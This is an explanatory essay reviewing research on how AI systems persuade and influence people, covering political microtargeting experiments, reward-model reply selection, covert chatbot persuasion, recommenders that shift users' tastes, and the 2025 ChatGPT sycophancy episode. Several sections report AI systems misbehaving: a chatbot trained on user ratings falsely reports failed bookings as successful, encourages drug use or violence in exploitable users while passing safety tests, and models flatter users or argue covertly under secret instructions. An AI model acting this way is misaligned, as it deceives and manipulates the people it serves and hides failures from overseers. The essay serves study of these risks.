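An algorithm that has 300 of a person's Facebook "likes" can infer their personality more accurately than their spouse can, according to *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*. To use that inference for persuasion, an advertiser also has to know which advertisement works best on people with a given trait.

Matz and colleagues tested this in 2017 by matching Facebook advertisements to people's extraversion or openness to experience. Their field experiment reached more than 3.5 million people, and *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* reports that the matching changed what people bought. Eckles and colleagues doubted this result because Facebook's algorithm had helped decide who saw each advertisement. A later study, *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*,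 found signs that Meta's advertising system had not distributed its advertisements at random either.

In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues randomly divided more than 5,000 people into four groups, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. One group read only plain facts. Another read a message picked at random, a third read the message that had done best in earlier tests, and the fourth read a message suited to people of their age, gender and party. The difference in effect between the random message and the best one shows how much a general model of people helps with persuasion, and any further gain from targeting shows how much a personal model adds.

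When all the messages were about the same policy, targeting increased persuasion by about 70%, although the benefit varied a lot between the two policies tested. MIT News reports that targeting by several attributes, such as ideology, age and moral values, worked no better than targeting by one. So a campaign could get the full benefit of targeting from a model of each person that includes only one attribute.

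### Switching personal information on and off

Language models can write a new message for each person, so a campaign no longer has to choose from a fixed set. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, built a web application that put people's answers about themselves into GPT-4's instructions. Some participants then read a message GPT-4 wrote for their own profile, some read one for a false profile, and others read one written without any profile.

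Hackenburg and Margetts tested messages on 8,587 people across four political issues. Correctly targeted messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and untargeted ones by 6.20, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.226). The 95% confidence interval implied by these figures for the effect of targeting runs from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.9, so a large benefit is unlikely. In its announcement of the study, the University of Oxford (2024) suggested that targeting showed no benefit partly because even the best models at the time could not reliably reproduce the opinions of narrow demographic groups.

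*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports that in live debates, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had personal information about the other debater. Without that information, its lead was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.31). Salvi and colleagues concluded that worries about personalisation are justified.

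The two comparisons with humans don't establish that the information made GPT-4 more persuasive. Suppose GPT-4 led humans by ten points with the information and by five without it, and each lead had a standard error of four points. Only the larger lead would be statistically significant, yet chance could easily explain the five-point difference between the leads. The relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with the information and GPT-4 without it.

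Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared a single generic message with messages customised for particular kinds of people and with interactive conversations. Nearly all of these approaches changed attitudes, by about 2.5 to 4 points, but neither the customised messages nor the conversations clearly did better than the generic one.

### What makes a model more persuasive

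Most of these experiments were too small to measure a gain of half a point. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the exception. It had 76,977 British participants and used 19 language models, which argued about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. On average, the models moved them 9.4 points further than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

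The researchers supplied personal information in three ways. They put the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included such information, or gave it to a second model that chose the replies. The last two methods also used nine facts such as age, education and party. The table compares the average gain from these methods with the gains from other changes.

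| Change | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies by forecast, in open-weight Llama models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies by forecast, in commercial models | 0.63 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |

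The gain from personal information is probably real, since its 95% confidence interval is 0.22 to 0.64, but it did not exceed one point with any method. The figure for computing power is less reliable for commercial models because their developers train them further in different ways. The two versions of GPT-4o, for example, were about the same size and differed mainly in that later training.

Some of the strategies that depend most on understanding the listener were less persuasive than a plain instruction to be persuasive. These included moral reframing, in which the model appeals to values its audience already holds, and deep canvassing, in which it first draws out the person's views and listens. The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with checkable claims. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion.

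Many of those claims were false. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling them to make up information didn't increase persuasion. In the 500 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, the models moved people's views by 15.9 points and made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

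The comparison may understate how much knowing a person helps a model persuade them. Even a model that starts with no information about people learns about them from what they say in a conversation, so the 0.43 points measure only the added effect of having information in advance. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, perhaps partly because the model adapted to what people said. But a conversation also contains more words and takes more of a person's time, and the experiments didn't separate these explanations.

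### Choosing the next reply with a forecast

An AI system can write many replies and send the one it predicts will be most persuasive. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) lists this among the ways AI could become more persuasive than people, and Hackenburg and colleagues built a system that does it.

They started with 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone. They used these to train another copy of GPT-4o, called a *reward model*, to read a conversation up to some point and forecast how much the person would be persuaded. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The reward model R scored them all, and the person saw only

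the reply r with the highest R(conversation so far, r)

The reward model learned from records of conversations rather than from a trial of each reply. But these records are less likely to mislead than the sales records in the advertising example. GPT-4o based each reply on the conversation so far, its instructions and any personal information it had, and it chose its words partly at random. Two conversations that had gone the same way could therefore continue differently by chance, which makes the records resemble a small randomised trial at every turn.

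Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this worked less well. It added only 0.26 points, a gain that chance could explain. One possible reason is that many of those conversations succeeded because the people in them were easy to persuade, meaning they had a high bₚ in the four-part formula for effects. Copying what was said to them doesn't show which words were persuasive. A reward model that compares 12 replies to the same person avoids this problem, because bₚ is the same for all 12.

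The selection formula also helps explain why the reward model did so little for commercial models. The gain from using a reward model depends on σ, the spread of the options' true effects. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model with smaller differences to choose between. Extra candidates would add little, because going from 12 to 20 raises m, the expected advantage of the highest forecast, only from 1.63 to 1.87 standard deviations.

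Adding the reward model raised the persuasive effect of the smallest Llama model in that experiment from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, which took roughly 50 times as much computing power to train. This is a clear case of prediction being converted into influence, because the forecast was used only to choose what to say. The experiment compared using a reward model with using none, so it doesn't show how much more a more accurate one would persuade people. A company could use the same method to seek any reaction it can record, including users' approval.

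### Against debaters and fundraisers

An AI system that relies on general knowledge of persuasion can already persuade people better than skilled humans can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly matched participants with a human or an AI system for a typed conversation about British policy, without telling them which it was. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, and how much further the AI systems moved it, in percentage points.

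| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The humans had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best performers in most groups. The debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance. In coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

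The AI's lead came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This supports the explanation that the lead depended on the number of claims, although the restriction also changed the replies' length and timing.

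The human persuaders didn't gain an advantage by attending to the individual either. They said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which they relied on facts. The persuaders chose their own approach, so the comparison wasn't randomised, but it fits the poor results of moral reframing and deep canvassing.

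The same team tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, compared with a conversation about something else. Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. Its strategy with everyone was to explain what a donation achieves.

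In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

Other experiments also show that models can change people's opinions without prolonged contact. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. PsyPost describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which a conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale.

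### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these participants had agreed to discuss a subject that the researchers chose. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) note in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that persuasion has two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. An experiment that pays people to talk about politics ensures that they receive the message.

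Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both steps. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and paid registered voters in three American states to use it. Those who already used another AI system could bring a document from it describing their preferences. After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

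- 1,422 got a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation
- 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot
- 632 kept the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end of the eight weeks

Covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On whether the government should pay every adult $1,500 a month, these effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The one-point shift could be due to chance, but the covert effect across all three questions was barely statistically significant.

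The effect was small partly because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had encountered it. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of having at least one conversation with the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had shifted as much as people did after an open conversation, the group's average shift would have been about 0.18 standard deviations, five times the actual figure. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

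Timing may explain some of the rest, because participants in the open conversation answered the questions immediately afterwards, while those in the covert group might have last heard an argument weeks before. Among people who had an opening for such a conversation in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect of actually getting the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. That estimate is only suggestive, because people's behaviour determined who was in this group. The researchers didn't measure how long the effect of the open conversation lasted.

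The trial also produced a forecast that was accurate but did not identify persuadable people. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have a chance to persuade them. The third of users with the highest predictions later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the lowest third, but they were no more persuaded.

People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Their use didn't fall detectably during the trial, but they were being paid to use it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might persuade people more, but would run a greater risk of losing them as users.

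Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, even though every campaign and intelligence agency has access to persuasive systems. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks it may be hard to turn persuasive ability into real-world influence. The covert trial supports them on political views in everyday conversation. But it tested a deliberately restrained instruction on one issue, and a company could train a model specifically to persuade.

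### Why studies of personalisation disagree

Reviews of this research report both clear gains from personalisation and no gain. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes four studies by Sandra Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which personalised messages from ChatGPT had significantly more influence than general ones. The difference between messages and conversations doesn't explain the disagreement, because Hackenburg and Margetts also tested written messages and found no benefit, while Salvi and colleagues reported a benefit from debates.

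Comparing correctly targeted messages with wrongly targeted ones exaggerates the benefit of targeting, because a message meant for the wrong person can be worse than a general one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals falsely presented as suited to the reader did worse than general appeals in both studies. Correctly personalised appeals did better than general ones in only one.

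Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, matched political advertisements to readers' personalities. They calculated that going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would lead another 2,490 of every 100,000 people to rate an advertisement as persuasive. From the worst possible mismatch, the increase would be 11,405. A campaign that would otherwise use a good general message should expect a smaller gain than either figure.

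The persuaders in these studies also had different information. Tappin and colleagues had already tested their messages on the public, so they could see how different groups responded. GPT-4 had to predict what would work from a person's profile alone. This may be why targeting added about 70% in Tappin and colleagues' study and nothing in the GPT-4 study, although the studies also covered different issues and their general messages differed in quality.

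Nearly all the gains from personalisation were measured right after a message or conversation. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues questioned people again after a month, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. If the 0.43-point gain from personal information fades at the same rate, it would fall to less than 0.2 points. Personalisation could still matter over time by changing how people use a system. In Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues' *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice on five successive days, and personalisation affected how they sought advice and shared information.

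Finally, some studies measure how persuasive people find a message, while others measure their opinions or actions. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust in it but had no consistent effect on their donations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work in which the AI conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that led people to act. A study that measures only ratings could therefore find a benefit from personalisation that does not carry over to votes or donations.

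*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) argues that asking whether personalisation works is not very useful, because a system can always ignore personal information and so should never do worse for having it. The paper suggests asking instead which kind of personalisation adds most, and how much. In practice, a system with personal information can do worse if it guesses wrongly about the person, for example by making an appeal suited to a different sort of reader.

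### General and personal models

For now, AI is persuasive mostly because it has a general model of how people respond to arguments. Personal information added about 5% to the average effect in the largest experiments, so withholding it from a persuasive model would reduce the model's influence only slightly. Requiring the model to be accurate might reduce its influence more, at least when it argues for something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could both raise and lower belief in conspiracy theories, and that instructing them to give only accurate information greatly weakened their ability to raise it.

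Personal information may add so little for two reasons. In the four-part formula, cᵢₚ is how well an action suits a particular person. It may be small, meaning that the arguments that work best on most people also work best on nearly everyone. In that case, better models of individuals won't help much. Or it may be large but hard to forecast from someone's age, politics and stated opinions. The experiments don't show which is right, because they varied the personal information given to the model without measuring how well it could forecast each person's reactions.

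A system could learn those reactions directly. *Can Personalization Persuade?* describes *persuasion profiles*, which estimate how well each method of persuasion works on a particular person and can be built by observing that person's responses. In small field studies by Maurits Kaptein and colleagues, messages that fitted these profiles did better. Most of the experiments with language models used descriptions of people rather than estimates of what persuades them.

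A chatbot that remembers its users could in principle build such profiles from their conversations. It would need many attempts with each person and a way to tell whether each one worked. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, the covert chatbot raised basic income with the average user only about twice in eight weeks, far too few times to learn which arguments work on that person. A chatbot might learn faster what influences everyday behavior, such as what people buy or how long they keep talking.

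## Systems trained on people's reactions

In the persuasion experiments, someone told the model what to argue for. A system can also come to influence people without that instruction if its developers train it to get a certain reaction and changing people is one way to get it.

Suppose a video service scores its recommender, the program that chooses what to show, on how often it predicts a viewer's next choice. One viewer picks sport 60% of the time and music the rest, in no predictable order. Predicting sport every time is wrong 40% of the time, and no better model of this viewer could lower that error rate. But if the service shows so much sport that the viewer starts picking it 90% of the time, the same prediction is wrong only 10% of the time, even though the system has no new information about the viewer.

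### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, calls predictions *performative* when they influence the outcome they predict. For example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant it thinks is likely to default, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Fybish and Susnjak give a more serious example, in which a forecast that a patient will probably die leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

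Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for how people behave once that model is in use. The model's *performative risk* is

PR(θ) = average error of model θ on D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, a developer can reduce the risk by choosing either a θ that fits people better or one that makes people easier to fit.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and their formulas also fit a news app. Say that half of the readers have a 60% chance of opening the evening bulletin and the other half have a 40% chance. The app promotes the bulletin more to readers with higher forecasts, so each ten points a forecast is above or below 50% moves the true chance three points in the same direction. If the app forecasts 60% for the keener readers, 63% of them open the bulletin. If it keeps retraining on the results, its forecast settles at 64.3%, where forecast and outcome agree. The forecast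 with the lowest average squared error is 75%, although only 67.5% of those readers then open the bulletin. Its error is 0.225, compared with 0.230 for the forecast that matches the outcome. The exaggerated forecast is further from the true rate, but it more than makes up for this by pushing readers away from 50%, where they are hardest to predict.

This incentive depends on how the developer scores the system. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events that it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecaster can pass very strict tests of calibration and still have the highest performative risk of all the models considered. For example, an app that somehow turned every reader's choice into a coin toss, and forecast 50% for everyone, would be perfectly calibrated. So good calibration is no evidence that a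 system hasn't changed people.

### Whether training finds the shortcut

A system that could improve its score by changing people won't necessarily do so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests when it does. In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. The program can therefore make its next task easier by making a worse prediction now.

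Ordinary training, which corrects the program after each error, almost never led to this trick. Krueger and colleagues then added a procedure that trains many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs that happened to make their own task easier scored well, so the procedure copied them, and with large populations the trick often took over. The researchers had changed only the training method, and they scored the programs the same way as before.

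They also built a toy news recommender. Its simulated readers become more interested in whatever topic they see first, and readers who like what they see return more often. With the copying procedure, the recommender became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. A recommender may have to predict readers fairly well before it can exploit them, or some recommenders may have been accurate because they had already changed their readers.

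*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to measuring what a better model of users adds. In its simulation, users gradually adopt tastes that suit what they expect to see. Users with some tastes choose less randomly, so they are easier to keep engaged. One recommender maximised engagement with the next item, and another maximised long-term engagement. The table scores each recommender's choices by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random items. The last row adds the paper's proposed remedy, a penalty for changing users' tastes.

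| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next item only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender moved almost everyone's tastes to the same point. It got the most engagement, but with items that were worthless when judged by the users' original tastes. The recommender that considered only the next item moved tastes in the same direction, but less far.

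These recommenders had trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would more likely train its recommender on a model of its users, so Carroll and colleagues fitted one to 7,500 records of past use. They built in how tastes lead to choices, but the model had to learn how tastes change. A long-term recommender trained on this model scored 6.40 for engagement with the simulated users, compared with 7.49 for the one trained on them directly. This is conversion in a simulation, because a perfect model of users let the recommender get more engagement from them than an imperfect one did.

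### Language models trained for a thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the same problem in chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained the chatbot towards replies rated thumbs-up and away from those rated thumbs-down.

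Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Users disliked hearing that a flight-booking tool had failed, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. When users wanted to take drugs or commit violence and rewarded encouragement, it learned to encourage them. When users were unsure about doing something harmful that they would enjoy in the short term, it left out the risks.

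The researchers then made only some of the users in therapy-style conversations *gameable*, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This still happened when these users weren't described as gullible.

A company might easily miss such behaviour. If encouragement raised approval among the 2% from, say, 20% to 90%, average approval would rise by only 1.4 points. Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. When 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot scored the same as before training.

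Knowing the individual mattered far more here than in the political persuasion experiments. Williams and colleagues gave their two kinds of user opposite reactions to the same reply, so a user's reaction depended heavily on the fit between reply and person (cᵢₚ in the four-part formula). The chatbot could identify the kind of user from the descriptions.

All three research teams designed their simulated users so that a system could get more reward by influencing them. Krueger and colleagues say that readers' interests shift in their simulation "by construction", and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to influence users. The experiments therefore show that training can produce systems that influence people when the setting allows it, but they don't show how much real people would be influenced. Williams and colleagues argue that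 their result needs only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies, which is plausible, but they did not test it on real people. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human ratings made models better at convincing real people that wrong answers were right.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally did something similar to its real users. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o released on 25 April made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

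Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the influence of the main training signal. OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the updated model seemed slightly "off", but that OpenAI released it because users had rated it well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of users. Random assignment could not protect against flattery, because the tests measured the same reaction that the training had encouraged. If flattery raises ratings, the flattering version will win even a well-run randomised trial that uses ratings as its outcome.

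The episode shows that training on real people's ratings can contribute to behaviour that earns approval without helping anyone. OpenAI's account doesn't measure how much users' beliefs or decisions changed. The behaviour didn't require a detailed model of each person, since flattery pleases many people.

Later research suggests the problem is wider than one update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Sycophancy also increased people's trust in the models. If trust leads to better ratings, and developers train on the ratings, each round of training could make the next model more sycophantic.

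A company can also get this result while aiming for something harmless. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training models to sound warmer raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief.

### Experiments on social media feeds

Social media companies rank posts largely by how users are likely to react. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned some Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political knowledge and polarisation did not change detectably.

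In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) left the ranking in place but showed 23,377 Facebook users about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources. They report no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes.

Switching an algorithm off may not undo its effects, however. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and became more conservative on some issues, while people who moved the other way showed no comparable change. One reason is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped. Neither switch had a significant effect on how people felt about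 the opposing party.

A more targeted change did shift feelings towards the other party, by about two points on a 100-point scale. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds for ten days.

Together, these experiments suggest that ranking strongly affects how much people use a platform, which is close to what the companies train for. Its effects on political attitudes are smaller and depend on what it promotes. Each experiment lasted a few months at most and changed the feeds of individuals while their friends and the news media carried on as before, so none could measure what ranking does to a whole society over ten years.

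### Why a platform's own records are not enough

Suppose political videos make up 10% of what a viewer watches in January and 60% by June, while the platform recommends more and more of them. Perhaps an election made her curious, and the recommender adjusted to her new interest. Or perhaps the recommender showed her a few political videos, and each one made her want another. The records would look the same in both cases, as with the advertisement and its buyers.

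Comparing her with other viewers doesn't solve the problem. A recommender that relies on people's histories treats those with the same history alike, so there may be nobody who resembled her in January and then got different recommendations. If the recommendations did differ, the reason may be something missing from the records. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as an intervention in Pearl's sense, so the limits of observational records apply to deployment too.

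Random assignment would help here too, but the researchers would have to offer both groups the same selection of videos afterwards. Otherwise, one group may click on more political videos only because its feed contains more of them.

### Proposed remedies

In a simulation, Carroll and colleagues used a penalty that lowers a recommender's score when its chosen items suit users' current tastes better than their original tastes, or better than the tastes they would have developed if shown random items. The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement somewhat. To apply it, though, a company must forecast how tastes would have developed under a different recommender. That requires a causal model of its users, which could also be used to train a recommender to exploit them.

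Another remedy is to make systems plan only a short way ahead, so that they gain nothing by changing people for the sake of later reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would enjoy them if he came to believe them. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one and gains 100 each time after that. A system that plans one step ahead doesn't show Bob any, but one that plans three or more steps ahead shows them to him until he believes them.

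The reverse is true of clickbait, which earns a click now but disappoints people later. Only a system with a short planning horizon favours it, and Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. OpenAI similarly attributed the flattery to too much weight on short-term feedback. A company that lengthens its system's planning to avoid flattery or clickbait may therefore give the system an incentive to cultivate users like Bob.

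It is also hard to be sure that a system is short-sighted. In another test by Krueger and colleagues, a program could give up half a point in one round to gain a full point in the next. It used a standard learning method set to consider only the current round's points, so it should never have made the sacrifice. Yet in three of five runs it did so 80–90% of the time. The program usually repeated its previous move, so one sacrifice often followed another, and the learning method attributed the point earned by the first to the second.

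Krueger and colleagues tried moving programs between copies of the environment so that no program would benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the incentive to influence one chosen variable, such as users' preferences. In their example, a robot is fetching an ice cream, and a person is standing on the shorter of two paths, beside a river. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts, and the short path earns 10 if it is clear. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river. Farquhar and colleagues score the robot as if the person stayed on the path whatever it does, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot will take the short path.

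In the toy news recommender, this method slowed the change in readers' interests without much loss of accuracy. It didn't stop the change, because these readers become more interested in anything they see, and even random recommendations altered their interests. The method removes a reason to influence people, so it is safe only if unintended influence does little harm. It also requires an estimate of what the variable would have been otherwise. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't supply that estimate, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions.

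Developers of language models have simpler options, and Williams and colleagues tested two. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning bad weather.

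In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) thinks the risk of manipulation is manageable if the same safety limits apply to every user. The results for the 2% suggest that a developer would have to check those limits on the users who are easiest to exploit, because an average over all users would hide a failure among them.

### Which changes count as bad

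All these remedies face the objection that useful systems are supposed to change people. A tutor or therapy chatbot that didn't change people would be a failure, and even a good search engine changes what its users believe. Someone therefore has to decide which changes a system should avoid.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible rules for which wishes a system should serve in 2024 and found a flaw in each. Serving people's current wishes at every moment rewards the system for changing Bob's wishes. Serving the wishes they started with can keep them in views they would have outgrown. Serving the wishes they would have developed without the system would prevent a tutor from aiming for anything its pupils wouldn't have come to value anyway.

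The most cautious rule allows a system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every person the user might become. It would rule out converting Bob to conspiracy theories, since the Bob who dislikes them would object. But if Bob already believed in them, it would also rule out talking him out of them, because the Bob who believes would object. In many of the examples Carroll and colleagues examined, the rule permits only doing nothing.

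They also describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. Data about her tastes can help the assistant predict both requests, but choosing which one to honour is a judgement about whether her earlier or later wishes should count. A developer who trains the assistant on Alice's ratings has already made that judgement in favour of what she wants when she gives the rating.

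## Tests that could detect the step from prediction to influence

A company that wants to know how much its model influences people has to run an experiment, because it can't use its ordinary records to separate that influence from people's own changes of mind. Google DeepMind published one such experiment in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), which tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the paper, manipulation means influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. Persuading someone with sound evidence doesn't count as manipulation.

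### An experiment on manipulation

Each participant dealt with one of three subjects and recorded a view from 0 to 100. In public policy, they judged a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they compared two supplements, one of which worked better but had a higher risk of side effects. The researchers had invented the funds and the supplements. They randomly divided participants into three groups:

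- people who talked with no AI, but turned over cards whose arguments favoured one side
- people who talked with Gemini when it had a secret goal of moving them to one side, and instructions not to deceive them
- people who talked with Gemini when it had a secret goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques

After at least five exchanges with Gemini, or after reading the cards, people gave their view again and had two chances to act on it. In public policy, they could sign a petition and donate some of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see an adviser and stake a bonus on their chosen investments. In health, they could ask to see an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The table compares the two Gemini groups with the group that read the cards.

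| Subject | Beliefs | Petition or adviser | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both Gemini groups changed more | Both signed more | No clear difference |
| Finance | Both Gemini groups changed more | No clear difference | Both staked money more often |
| Health | Mixed | No clear difference | No clear difference |

In health, Gemini with manipulative instructions reversed more people's preferences than the cards did. Without those instructions, it was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training made it duller on medical subjects. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. These results all compare Gemini with one-sided cards, so they would look different if the comparison group had read nothing.

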